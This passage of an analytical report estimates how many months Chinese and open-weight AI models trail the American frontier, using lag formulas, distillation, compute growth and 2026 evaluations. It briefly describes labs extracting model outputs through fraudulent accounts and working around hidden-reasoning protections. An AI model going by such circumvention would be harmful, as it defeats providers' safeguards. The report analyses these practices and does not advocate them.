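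Weighting those three estimates by precision gives a g of about 2.8, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 4.3. The lag for a tenfold gap would then be 19 to 48 months, well above Ho's best guess of 12 months. Pooling may suit Tadepalli's purpose, but it would be a poor way to find the rate needed to calculate a lag, because the two training studies leave out post-training gains and averaging cannot restore them.

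Errors that the studies share do not average out either. The 2024 study and the image-classifier study both use a time trend to represent improvements in methods, so Whitfill's objection about labs with different methods applies to both. Ho and Scher had already taken the 2024 study into account, so pooling their credible intervals with the other estimates would count some evidence twice. Ho was also a lead author of both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper.

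Listing only the central estimates discards each study's own uncertainty. *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, which implies a lag of 7 to 25 months for a tenfold gap and leaves out the slow cases in Ho's interval. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which implies 15 to 40 months and leaves out the fast cases.

It is more honest to carry each interval through the formula separately, stating its type and level, and then choose the one that fits the question. For a rival who has to match a complete model, Ho's interval probably fits best, although it is one person's judgement, because he tried to account for post-training and the weaknesses of the other studies.

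### How growth in the rival's compute narrows the range

If the rival's compute also grows, by a factor of h a year, then T = ln R / (ln g + ln h), and the uncertain rate is only part of the denominator. The table covers a tenfold gap with two growth rates for compute: fivefold a year, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most compute-intensive models, and a slower twofold.

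| Yearly growth of the rival's compute | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 | Longest lag ÷ shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | 12 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Twofold | 20 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Fivefold | 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2.4 |

At fivefold growth, moving g from one end of Ho's interval to the other changes the lag by 7 months instead of 33. The skew also almost disappears. With the earlier weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, the average lag is now 7.8 months, compared with 7.1 at the central rate. Rates near 1 no longer produce extremely long lags, because new chips would close the gap in 17 months even if methods never improved, compared with 40 months at twofold growth.

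The calculation by Whitfill and colleagues gives another reason for the narrower range. They get the rate of algorithmic progress, g, by subtracting compute growth from total growth, so if they overestimate compute growth, they underestimate g by the same amount and the total does not change. For a rival whose compute grows at the same pace as in their data, the lag depends only on the total, so an error in dividing progress between chips and methods does not affect it. They estimate that a 1% increase in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. Combined with METR's seven-month doubling time for the horizon, this implies that effective compute grows about 14-fold a year and that a tenfold gap corresponds to a lag of 10.6 months. The 0.45 figure is still uncertain.

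The narrowing is only as reliable as the forecast of h. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth is likely to slow soon. Investors would have to commit hundreds of billions of dollars on uncertain returns, so Epoch AI expects them to build in smaller steps and see what each one earns. Larger projects also take longer to go from decision to finished product. OpenAI's projections, which Whitfill and colleagues use, show its compute growing at close to the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. A rival under export controls could slow down sooner.

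Slower compute growth might also slow algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the discovery of better methods is limited by the compute available for experiments, not the number of researchers. Under that assumption, if compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, efficiency growth halves too. If efficiency grows threefold a year (g = 3) and compute fivefold (h = 5), a tenfold gap gives a lag of 10 months. If only the rival's compute growth halved, to 2.2-fold a year, the lag would be 14.5 months. If a slowdown across the industry also cut g to 1.7, the lag would be 20 months.

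Their assumption is open to dispute. When they add researchers to the model and halve only the growth of compute, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. If their assumption is even roughly right, g and h tend to be low together or high together. An analyst who treats the two as independent will then underestimate the chance of a very long or a very short lag.

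## Why a rival with less compute may progress faster or slower than the average rate

The lag formula uses one rate of algorithmic progress, g, for both developers. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute may progress faster than g because it can learn from models and methods the leader has already developed. It may instead progress more slowly, because some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones and because finding new methods takes compute. The time the rival needs to match an existing model depends on the rival's own rate.

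### Training on the leader's outputs

To distil a competitor's model, a developer sends it many questions or tasks and trains its own model on the answers. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes this in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026). In the original technique, from 2015, the student model learns to copy the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models do not reveal those probabilities, so a competitor gets only text.

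Suppose that training on the leader's outputs cuts the compute needed to match its model by a factor S. The lag becomes

T = (ln R − ln S) / (ln g + ln h)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year (g = 3), distilling the leader's model to halve that compute (S = 2) shortens the lag by 8 months when the rival's compute is fixed and by 3 months when it grows fivefold a year. However large S is, the rival still has to wait for the leader to release the model, then collect its outputs and train on them. An analyst who takes g from a study that includes distilled models should leave S out, because g already includes part of the saving.

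Distillation mainly helps a rival match a level of capability that another developer has already reached. Lambert thinks this limit is looser than people assume, because a student model can sometimes surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was for a time ahead of its larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good internal distillation from Opus. But Anthropic could use unreleased versions of Opus as teachers, while an outside rival can use only the models the leader sells.

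Lambert also describes distillation as a way to get more compute. A lab with money but too few chips can pay an American company to generate training data on that company's chips. He thinks getting access to a banned model is much easier than smuggling in and setting up tens of thousands of chips. The purchased outputs make R in the formula slightly smaller than a chip count suggests.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese labs

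Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, with over 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 13 million by MiniMax. In May, Anthropic argued that Chinese labs had stayed close to the frontier only through talent, distillation and evasion of chip controls. It cited a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese labs use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines. The White House science office published a memo on the subject, which commentators at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai read as an attempt to keep access to leading models, and the competition around them, in line with American interests.

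Lambert replied on the day of the February accusation that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to noticeably affect its next model. The other two labs might have collected 150–400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of example answers used for Olmo 3, and he thought it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. But training on a strong model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, and labs must do research to find out which outputs help. He did not consider distillation crucial to what Chinese labs achieve in post-training, and doubted that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag.

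Lambert's main technical argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens the behaviour behind its successful attempts. Generating the attempts takes most of the compute, and a lab can't buy them from a competitor because they have to come from the model being trained. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says distillation helps most at an earlier stage, when a lab trains its model on perhaps a million worked answers to get it started in a new field. His example is a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. He expects distillation to help less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. Distilling from the strongest model also often doesn't give the best results, so cutting off the newest American models might not slow a Chinese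 lab much.

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, reaches a similar conclusion in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). American labs pay human experts, through companies such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese labs get much of the same material from American models because it is far cheaper, but China has plenty of experts who could write it. Millidge also notes that DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model without borrowed examples. That version was less efficient and slightly odd, but it worked. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts a temporary setback if these labs lost access to American models' output, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies with their own data.

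Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the models in question, while Millidge says that Zyphra distils too and Lambert builds open models partly from synthetic data. None of them denies that distillation saves time and money on data. They disagree about how many months it saves, which cannot be worked out from the number of exchanges.

ChinaTalk's estimate, quoted earlier, gives a rough upper bound on the benefit of distillation. If China is 6.5 months behind now and would be 13–14 months behind without following American labs so closely, then following them saves about seven months. When effective compute grows 13-fold a year, seven months corresponds to a four- to fivefold saving in compute. This includes everything Chinese labs learn from American ones, so distillation alone should save less.

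### Copied methods and hired researchers

Developers can also learn about a competitor's model without training on its outputs. According to the AI Futures Project, they talk to it, read the papers and technical documents about it, and hire the people who built it. The group thinks this constant leakage is why the large American and Chinese companies are within about a year of each other. American labs also use what Chinese labs discover.

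Copying can push the rival's rate well above g for a time. At g = 3, a rival whose methods are a year out of date is a third as efficient as the leader. If it hires the right people and closes that gap within a year, its efficiency rises ninefold in that year, threefold from ordinary progress and threefold from catching up. It then returns to the shared rate, because it has nothing left to copy. In the lag formula with a delay, copying or stealing methods can reduce d to zero but no lower. Stealing the finished model removes the lag altogether.

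A follower also benefits from knowing which ideas succeeded. Many methods that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI and whom Ho quotes in his essay for Epoch AI. The leader spends compute discovering these failures. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2, and became important only at a much larger scale. Once OpenAI had released o1, other labs knew the idea was worth a large amount of compute. Such knowledge lets the follower run fewer experiments, which shortens d, but it doesn't reduce the size of the final training run.

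### Gains that grow with scale

The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in every run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small LSTMs and transformers, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, on the same web text. The current version of the paper reports that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one point and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, close to the 6.3-fold and 26-fold gains that Ho described.

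The gain grows because the two curves have different slopes. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, and fitted the rest to

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is now the compute of any run. They found α = 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the removable loss by 19% for a transformer and 14% for an LSTM. As a result, the transformer's efficiency gain grows about 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute. The smaller changes made to transformers after 2017 hardly affected the slope, and together they were worth less than tenfold.

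By Ho's reading of the earlier version, extending these lines to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. The current version stops at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023, and gives a 3,360-fold gain. This includes factors of 352 from the transformer and 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about a sevenfold gain, or nearly two years of progress.

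Because the extrapolation is so long, a small error in either slope has a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The LSTM slope is more likely to be wrong than the other, because few people have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs. Some earlier studies found little difference in slope between architectures. The experiments also didn't directly measure the effects of post-training or better data.

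Suppose, even so, that new methods often work like this. A steeper method that both sides already use doesn't change the lag, because the rival still needs R times more compute to match the leader. The trouble comes with new methods, which help the leader more. Let g be the yearly gain at the leader's scale, and suppose the gain shrinks by a factor of R^k for a developer with R times less compute. The rival's own rate is then g / R^k, and with fixed compute the lag is

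T = ln R / (ln g − k × ln R)

If k is zero, this is the ordinary formula. The change from LSTMs to transformers had a total k of about 0.4. One such change every eight years would give an average k of 0.05 a year, and one every four years would give 0.1. The lags below are in months and assume g = 3.

| Compute ratio R | Same gain at every scale | k = 0.05 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
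| 10 | 25 | 28 | 32 |
| 30 | 37 | 44 | 54 |
| 100 | 50 | 64 | 87 |

For two developers that are fairly close in compute, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty in g. For a hundredfold gap it can add years, and if R^k is as large as g, the rival never catches up without more chips. Adding chips both increases the rival's compute and makes the steeper methods more effective. Suppose a new method is worth tenfold at 10²⁶ FLOP but only fourfold at 10²⁵. A rival at 10²⁵ that adopts it is still short by a factor of 2.5, but could close that gap with 1.9 times as many chips.

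Fixed compute may be a bigger problem than the table suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the paper's earlier figures to compare two measures of progress from 2017 to 2025. Measured at the growing compute of the largest models, efficiency doubled about every seven months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the transformer. A tenfold gap would take 23 months to close at the first rate and 43 at the second. A rival with fixed compute is closer to the second case, but most published estimates of g describe something like the first.

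The estimated rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. The second comparison is the relevant one for a rival trying to catch up with a current model, because the rival already has transformers. Forethought cites other studies in which the mixture-of-experts gain is larger than twofold and grows with compute, so the true rate is probably above zero.

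Not every gain favours large runs. Forethought also cites work that found filtering training data helps small runs but hurts very large ones, and a method like that would help a rival with less compute catch up. Ho suspects that efficiency gains come mainly from better data, which may not depend much on scale. He notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

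### Research also needs compute

A rival that cannot copy a method has to discover it, which takes experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes advances that help at any scale from those that help mainly with a lot of compute. In tests on small models, three advances that help at any scale together made training 3.5 times more efficient. Those that depend on compute were useless or harmful in the smallest models and did better as the models grew. The paper also estimates that the transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain, using training costs from the original transformer paper.

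Henry Josephson, one of the team, argues that this gives developers with more compute a research advantage. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he estimates that compute-dependent advances account for about 99% of the total gain. His example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. A developer limited to small experiments could easily have dropped it.

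Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might speed up its own development, objected that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many of these effects. If Josephson is right, a Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's compute can still run the useful experiments, but fewer of them at a time. The minimum compute needed for those experiments would exclude universities and small companies much sooner than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

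The model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a way to calculate the cost of having fewer experiments. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and E the compute spent on experiments. They assume that

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady percentage, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. If compute grows fivefold a year and g is 3, then λ/β is ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68.

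Now suppose that a rival learns nothing from anyone. It has a tenth of the compute, growing fivefold a year like the leader's. Under the model its methods are 10^0.68, or 4.8, times less efficient, so a tenfold gap in compute is a 48-fold gap in effective compute. The rival needs 17 months to close it, compared with 10 months if both sides share every method. The result has a simple explanation. In 17 months the rival will have as much compute as the leader has today, and will have made the same discoveries along the way:

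T = ln R / ln h

A rival with fixed compute does much worse. In the model, its progress keeps slowing because ideas get harder to find and its experiments do not grow.

Whitfill and colleagues chose their assumption partly for simplicity. If the number of researchers also matters, a rival with as many good researchers as the leader could lose less. The AI Futures Project considers a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times and concludes that it would hardly matter, because in its model compute is the bottleneck and a thousand times as much research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold. But if the speed-up follows a simple power law, those figures imply that two to four times the talent would speed up progress 1.4- to 1.9-fold. That would save a rival doing its own research several months, so the group seems too dismissive even by its own figures.

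Anthropic makes the general claim most firmly, calling algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". The first part fits the evidence above. The claim that they are not a substitute holds for staying in the lead, but a rival that only wants to match an existing model can substitute efficiency for compute.

### Whether scarcity makes a developer efficient

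Some observers worry that export controls will push Chinese labs to find better methods. They usually cite DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s and performed no better. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that chip controls cannot stop progress, even if they slow it.

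The elevenfold difference probably overstates how much scarcity helped DeepSeek. Shah considered Llama 3.1, an older model, wasteful of compute, and Amodei found DeepSeek-V3 roughly on trend when he compared it with other American models. According to the AI Futures Project, DeepSeek bought a large number of chips shortly before the controls took effect, and its spending was probably closer to $1.6 billion than to the $6 million in early reports, which left out most of the total. The project also found that American models from about the same time as DeepSeek's R1 probably gave more performance for their price.

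DeepSeek's case also suggests that a shortage of compute does not reliably produce enough efficiency to make up for it. DeepSeek relied on a mixture of experts, an idea from 1991 that Google researchers had applied to language models by 2017. Josephson notes that the most important methods in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale, so a lab with very little compute would have gained less from them. DeepSeek's chief executive has also said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

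Scarce compute probably still makes a rival somewhat more efficient. Lambert thinks necessity has made Chinese labs slightly more efficient and good at distillation. He says they also prepare for benchmarks differently, which makes them look closer to the frontier than they are. But labs with plenty of compute want efficiency too, and Amodei points out that they use the compute they save to train a better model. If scarcity made a rival's methods 1.5 times as efficient as the leader's, a tenfold gap would shrink by about two months with fivefold compute growth, or four months with fixed compute. The rival's methods would have to be ten times as efficient as the leader's to cancel the gap, and nobody has shown an advantage of that size.

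### What secrecy does to the lag

Leading labs can lengthen the diffusion delay, d, by publishing less, guarding their code and limiting access to their models. The table gives the lag in months for a tenfold compute gap when the rival's compute grows fivefold a year.

| Diffusion delay | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 months | 14 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
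| 12 months | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| 17 months | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Secrecy helps the leader most when methods improve quickly, since the rival then misses more in each month of delay. It also makes the lag less sensitive to g, the uncertain rate of improvement. With a one-year delay, the lag changes by only about two months across Ho's interval for g. With a 17-month delay, the lag doesn't depend on g at all, because the rival's methods are as old as the leader's lead is long. The isolated rival in the previous calculation also lags by 17 months. By then, a rival whose compute is growing would have found the methods for itself, so secrecy could not keep it much further behind.

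Forethought gives another reason to doubt that secrets last indefinitely. A method whose gains grow with scale becomes more obvious as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the transformer yet, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM on 2026 hardware.

Labs already hide some of the output that a rival would most like to train on. OpenAI did not show users the full reasoning of its early reasoning models, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably because it feared distillation. Lambert says that answers without the reasoning are very hard to train on, but that Chinese labs extract the reasoning by working around the service's intended behaviour. He thinks distillation would be far harder to restrict than chip shipments, and he doesn't expect any leading lab to stop selling access to its models. Labs can still limit access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did in April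 2026 when it released Mythos Preview only to chosen partners.

Stricter security could slow the leader. The AI Futures Project suggests that many researchers would quit if their lab moved them to a guarded military base and banned their phones. That would delay the leader's next model, but it would not change how far the rival lags behind the existing one. Chinese labs are also becoming more secretive. Anthropic reports that they now seem to be keeping their best models closed, which would slow the spread of methods between Chinese companies and back to American ones.

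## Predicted lags compared with observed ones

Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year (g = 10), and the rival's own compute grows fivefold a year (h = 5). The formula puts the rival seven months behind, which is the average lag Epoch AI measured between Chinese and American models. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because compute ratios of 5 to 15 combined with other defensible values of g and h give lags from 5 to 30 months. Measured lags can still rule out some combinations of inputs and provide a baseline for judging forecasts.

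### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. These figures date from around the start of 2026, so they do not cover that year's releases.

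The lag of any single model is much less certain than the average lag. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model from July 2025, scored 145.3 on the index, with a confidence interval of 141.9 to 148.4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released four months earlier, and xAI's Grok 4, released two weeks earlier, both scored inside that interval.

In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in its own tests and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. Much like the *Rosetta Stone* paper, CAISI estimated a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It weighted cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, then drew a trend line through each country's best models.

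In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing results, and some of them were not public. On three mathematics tests, V4 scored 96–97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

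Two months later the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks alone it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

### Open-weight models and cyber tasks

Many of the lags analysts measured in 2026 are between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, which developers only sell access to. This comparison is a usable substitute for comparing the two countries because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese.

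Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months in October 2025. For models released from January 2026, it found an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Later results on narrower subjects show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6–7 months on cyber tasks for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in October 2026, and about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of half-built furniture.

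The UK's AI Security Institute measured cyber skills in two ways in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. The models also had to carry out long attacks on simulated company networks without help. On one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it.

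AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its tests of models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates the lag, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the long attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and warns against extending its results to other capabilities.

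*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the lag on 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on each. About 110 such measurements give a current lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since, whereas AISI found that the lag on cyber tasks narrowed. The results since July 2024 are nearly the same when only Chinese open models are included.

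GLM-5.2's measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal project by yaroslavvb (2026), found it level on the Artificial Analysis index with GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Comparable American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
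| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |

### Running the formula backwards

The R^(1/T) calculation used to test published conversions also works on measured lags. For a lag of seven months, 1/T is 12/7, so a tenfold ratio implies that the rival's effective compute grows about 52-fold a year (10^(12/7)). A fivefold ratio implies growth of about 16-fold a year, and a twofold ratio about 3.3-fold.

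If the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, dividing by five leaves the software rate, g. The table shows the result for Epoch AI's average lag and for both ends of its range.

| Compute ratio R | g for a 4-month lag | g for a 7-month lag | g for a 14-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

For a seven-month lag, the tenfold compute ratio gives Anson Ho's best guess for g, and the fivefold ratio gives the older estimate of 3. The twofold ratio gives a g below 1, which would mean that a model of fixed ability takes more compute to train every year, and every study of algorithmic progress contradicts that.

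A rival with half the leader's compute, growing fivefold a year, would take 5.2 months to reach the amount the leader started with, even if its methods never improved. After seven months it would have 1.3 times that amount. If it has only just matched the leader's old model by then, either it is using its compute less efficiently than the leader did seven months earlier, or the ratio or growth rate is wrong.

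The ratio is the most likely source of the mismatch. The ratio of 2 comes from the AI Futures Project's assumption that China pools its chips in one project, but the leading Chinese models of 2025 came from separate companies. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. For two of the strongest Chinese models released in the following months, it estimates 1.5 × 10²⁵ (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) and 4.2 × 10²⁴ (Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking). The ratios are therefore 4.4 and 16, though Epoch AI labels the GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max figures speculative. With a seven-month lag and fivefold growth, these ratios imply g values of 2.5 and 22.

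The same estimates cast doubt on fivefold growth in compute. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2024, and its successor V3.1 took 3.6 × 10²⁴ in August 2025. The main open models that Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot released in 2025 all took between 4.2 and 4.8 × 10²⁴, except Qwen3-Max. If the rival's compute did not grow at all, all of the 3.3-, 16- or 52-fold growth would have to come from software and what the rival learns from the leader. The twofold ratio would then be possible, and the tenfold one would need a rate at the top of Ho's interval.

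Run sizes also leave out a growing share of the compute. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training would rise from about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training would fall from 67% to 7%. Two labs with similar pre-training runs could therefore differ greatly in total training compute, in which case the true R would be larger than the run sizes suggest.

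The remaining explanation is that the rival has a disadvantage the compute ratio leaves out, such as a delay in getting new methods. With R = 2 and h = 5, a seven-month lag requires a delay of about 10 months at g = 3 and 8 months at g = 10. Poorer data or fewer experiments would also lengthen the lag. The rival's total efficiency deficit would have to be about 2.4-fold at g = 3 and 4.9-fold at g = 10.

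A more useful test is to predict the lag from the compute gap. According to the AI Futures Project's company compute shares for 2024, American leaders had 5 to 15 times as much compute as DeepSeek. With g = 10 and fivefold compute growth, the predicted lag is 5 to 8 months, which matches most of the measurements. With g = 3 and no growth, it is 18 to 30 months, much longer than anyone has measured. Those values would fit a seven-month lag only if learning from American models cut the compute Chinese labs needed by a factor of 3 to 8. The measurements therefore point to rapid software progress, growing Chinese compute or a lot of learning from the leader, but we can't tell from them how much each contributes.

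A measured lag also can't fix the rate g precisely. If the compute gap is tenfold and compute grows fivefold a year, the eight-month lag CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro implies a g of about 6, while Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models implies 200.

The date of the ratio matters too. When a model from April 2026 matches one from August 2025, R should be the ratio in August 2025. Pairing this lag with a ratio from late 2026, after the gap had widened, gives too high a rate.

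### What two forecasts require

The AI Futures Project's scenario keeps China three to six months behind through 2028, while Anthropic says the United States could secure a 12-to-24-month lead. The table gives the compute ratio each lag requires if both sides use the same methods.

| Lag | g = 3, h = 2 | g = 3, h = 5 | g = 10, h = 2 | g = 10, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
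| 6 months | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 12 months | 6 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| 24 months | 36 | 225 | 400 | 2,500 |

#### Three to six months through 2028

The AI Futures Project assumes a ratio (R) of 1.5 to 2 between the leading projects, which by itself gives a lag of three months or less when Chinese compute grows fivefold a year (g = 5). The lag would match the forecast range only if American methods took about three months to reach China at the low end (R = 1.5) and seven months at the high end (R = 2). These delays are nearly the same at g = 3 and g = 10, and close to the three to seven months that labs have taken to reproduce new methods.

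Pooled chips and leaked methods keep the lag short in the scenario. The group argues that China's hardware disadvantage keeps the lag from closing. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and the group tentatively estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. It expects the decisive period, when AI systems speed up AI research, to come in 2027 and 2028, before Chinese chipmakers can catch up. It does not think China's large electricity supply will matter by then, because chips are the scarcer input.

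The forecast depends on that timing. If American enforcement stays weak, the group expects a slight lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it expects a strong lead lasting until 2035 or later.

China has not visibly pooled its chips. In November 2026 the leading Chinese models still came from separate companies, although a secret national project would not show up in public rankings. Without pooling, the larger company-level ratios apply, and at g = 10 and h = 5 they predict a lag of 5 to 8 months. The lags measured in 2026 fall on both sides of six months, so they do not refute the forecast, but they may be partly due to China being short of compute in ways the scenario did not assume.

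The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. A six-month lag corresponds to a 3.9-fold difference in effective compute when g is 3 and h is 5. If AI systems raised g to 50, the same lag would correspond to an almost 16-fold difference.

#### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic says the current American lead is "at least several months" but that estimates are uncertain. It attributes much of China's progress to distillation and the evasion of chip controls, so it expects the lead to grow if Washington stops both. It also expects the lead to reinforce itself, because the best models increasingly help to build their successors. In its favourable scenario, China would not match the big advances of 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

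The 12-month end of the range is achievable. With the elevenfold compute ratio that Anthropic quotes and Chinese compute growing fivefold a year, a 12-month lag requires a diffusion delay of about three months at g = 3 and eight months at g = 10. If tighter controls held Chinese growth to twofold a year, the lag with no diffusion delay would be 16 months at g = 3 and just under 10 months at g = 10.

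A two-year lead is much harder to achieve. In the research model that Whitfill and colleagues use, a rival whose compute grew fivefold a year would close an elevenfold gap in 18 months, even if it learned nothing from American labs. A 24-month lead therefore requires Chinese compute to grow less than about 3.3-fold a year. At twofold growth, it also requires a delay of 13 months at g = 3, or 19 months at g = 10. Stopping distillation would not cause delays that long while Chinese labs can still read papers, hire researchers and study American products. A much larger compute ratio could produce a two-year lead instead, and the Institute for Progress's figures of 21 to 49 for a year without exports or smuggling show that such a ratio is possible.

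Some evidence supports the direction Anthropic predicts. Lennart Heim told *Time* that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*). In late November 2026, after the new American rule on rented chips and Anthropic's announcement of stronger defences against distillation, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that a lag of three to six months could grow to nine. It also cited a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had fewer advanced chips. The nine-month figure is a journalist's estimate and is still below Anthropic's range.

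The two forecasts are compatible because the AI Futures Project assumes weak enforcement and Anthropic assumes strong enforcement. Neither shows that the lead it predicts would be long enough for any particular purpose. Amodei has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked people in Washington how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable, and nobody had a clear answer.

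### Why measured lags mislead

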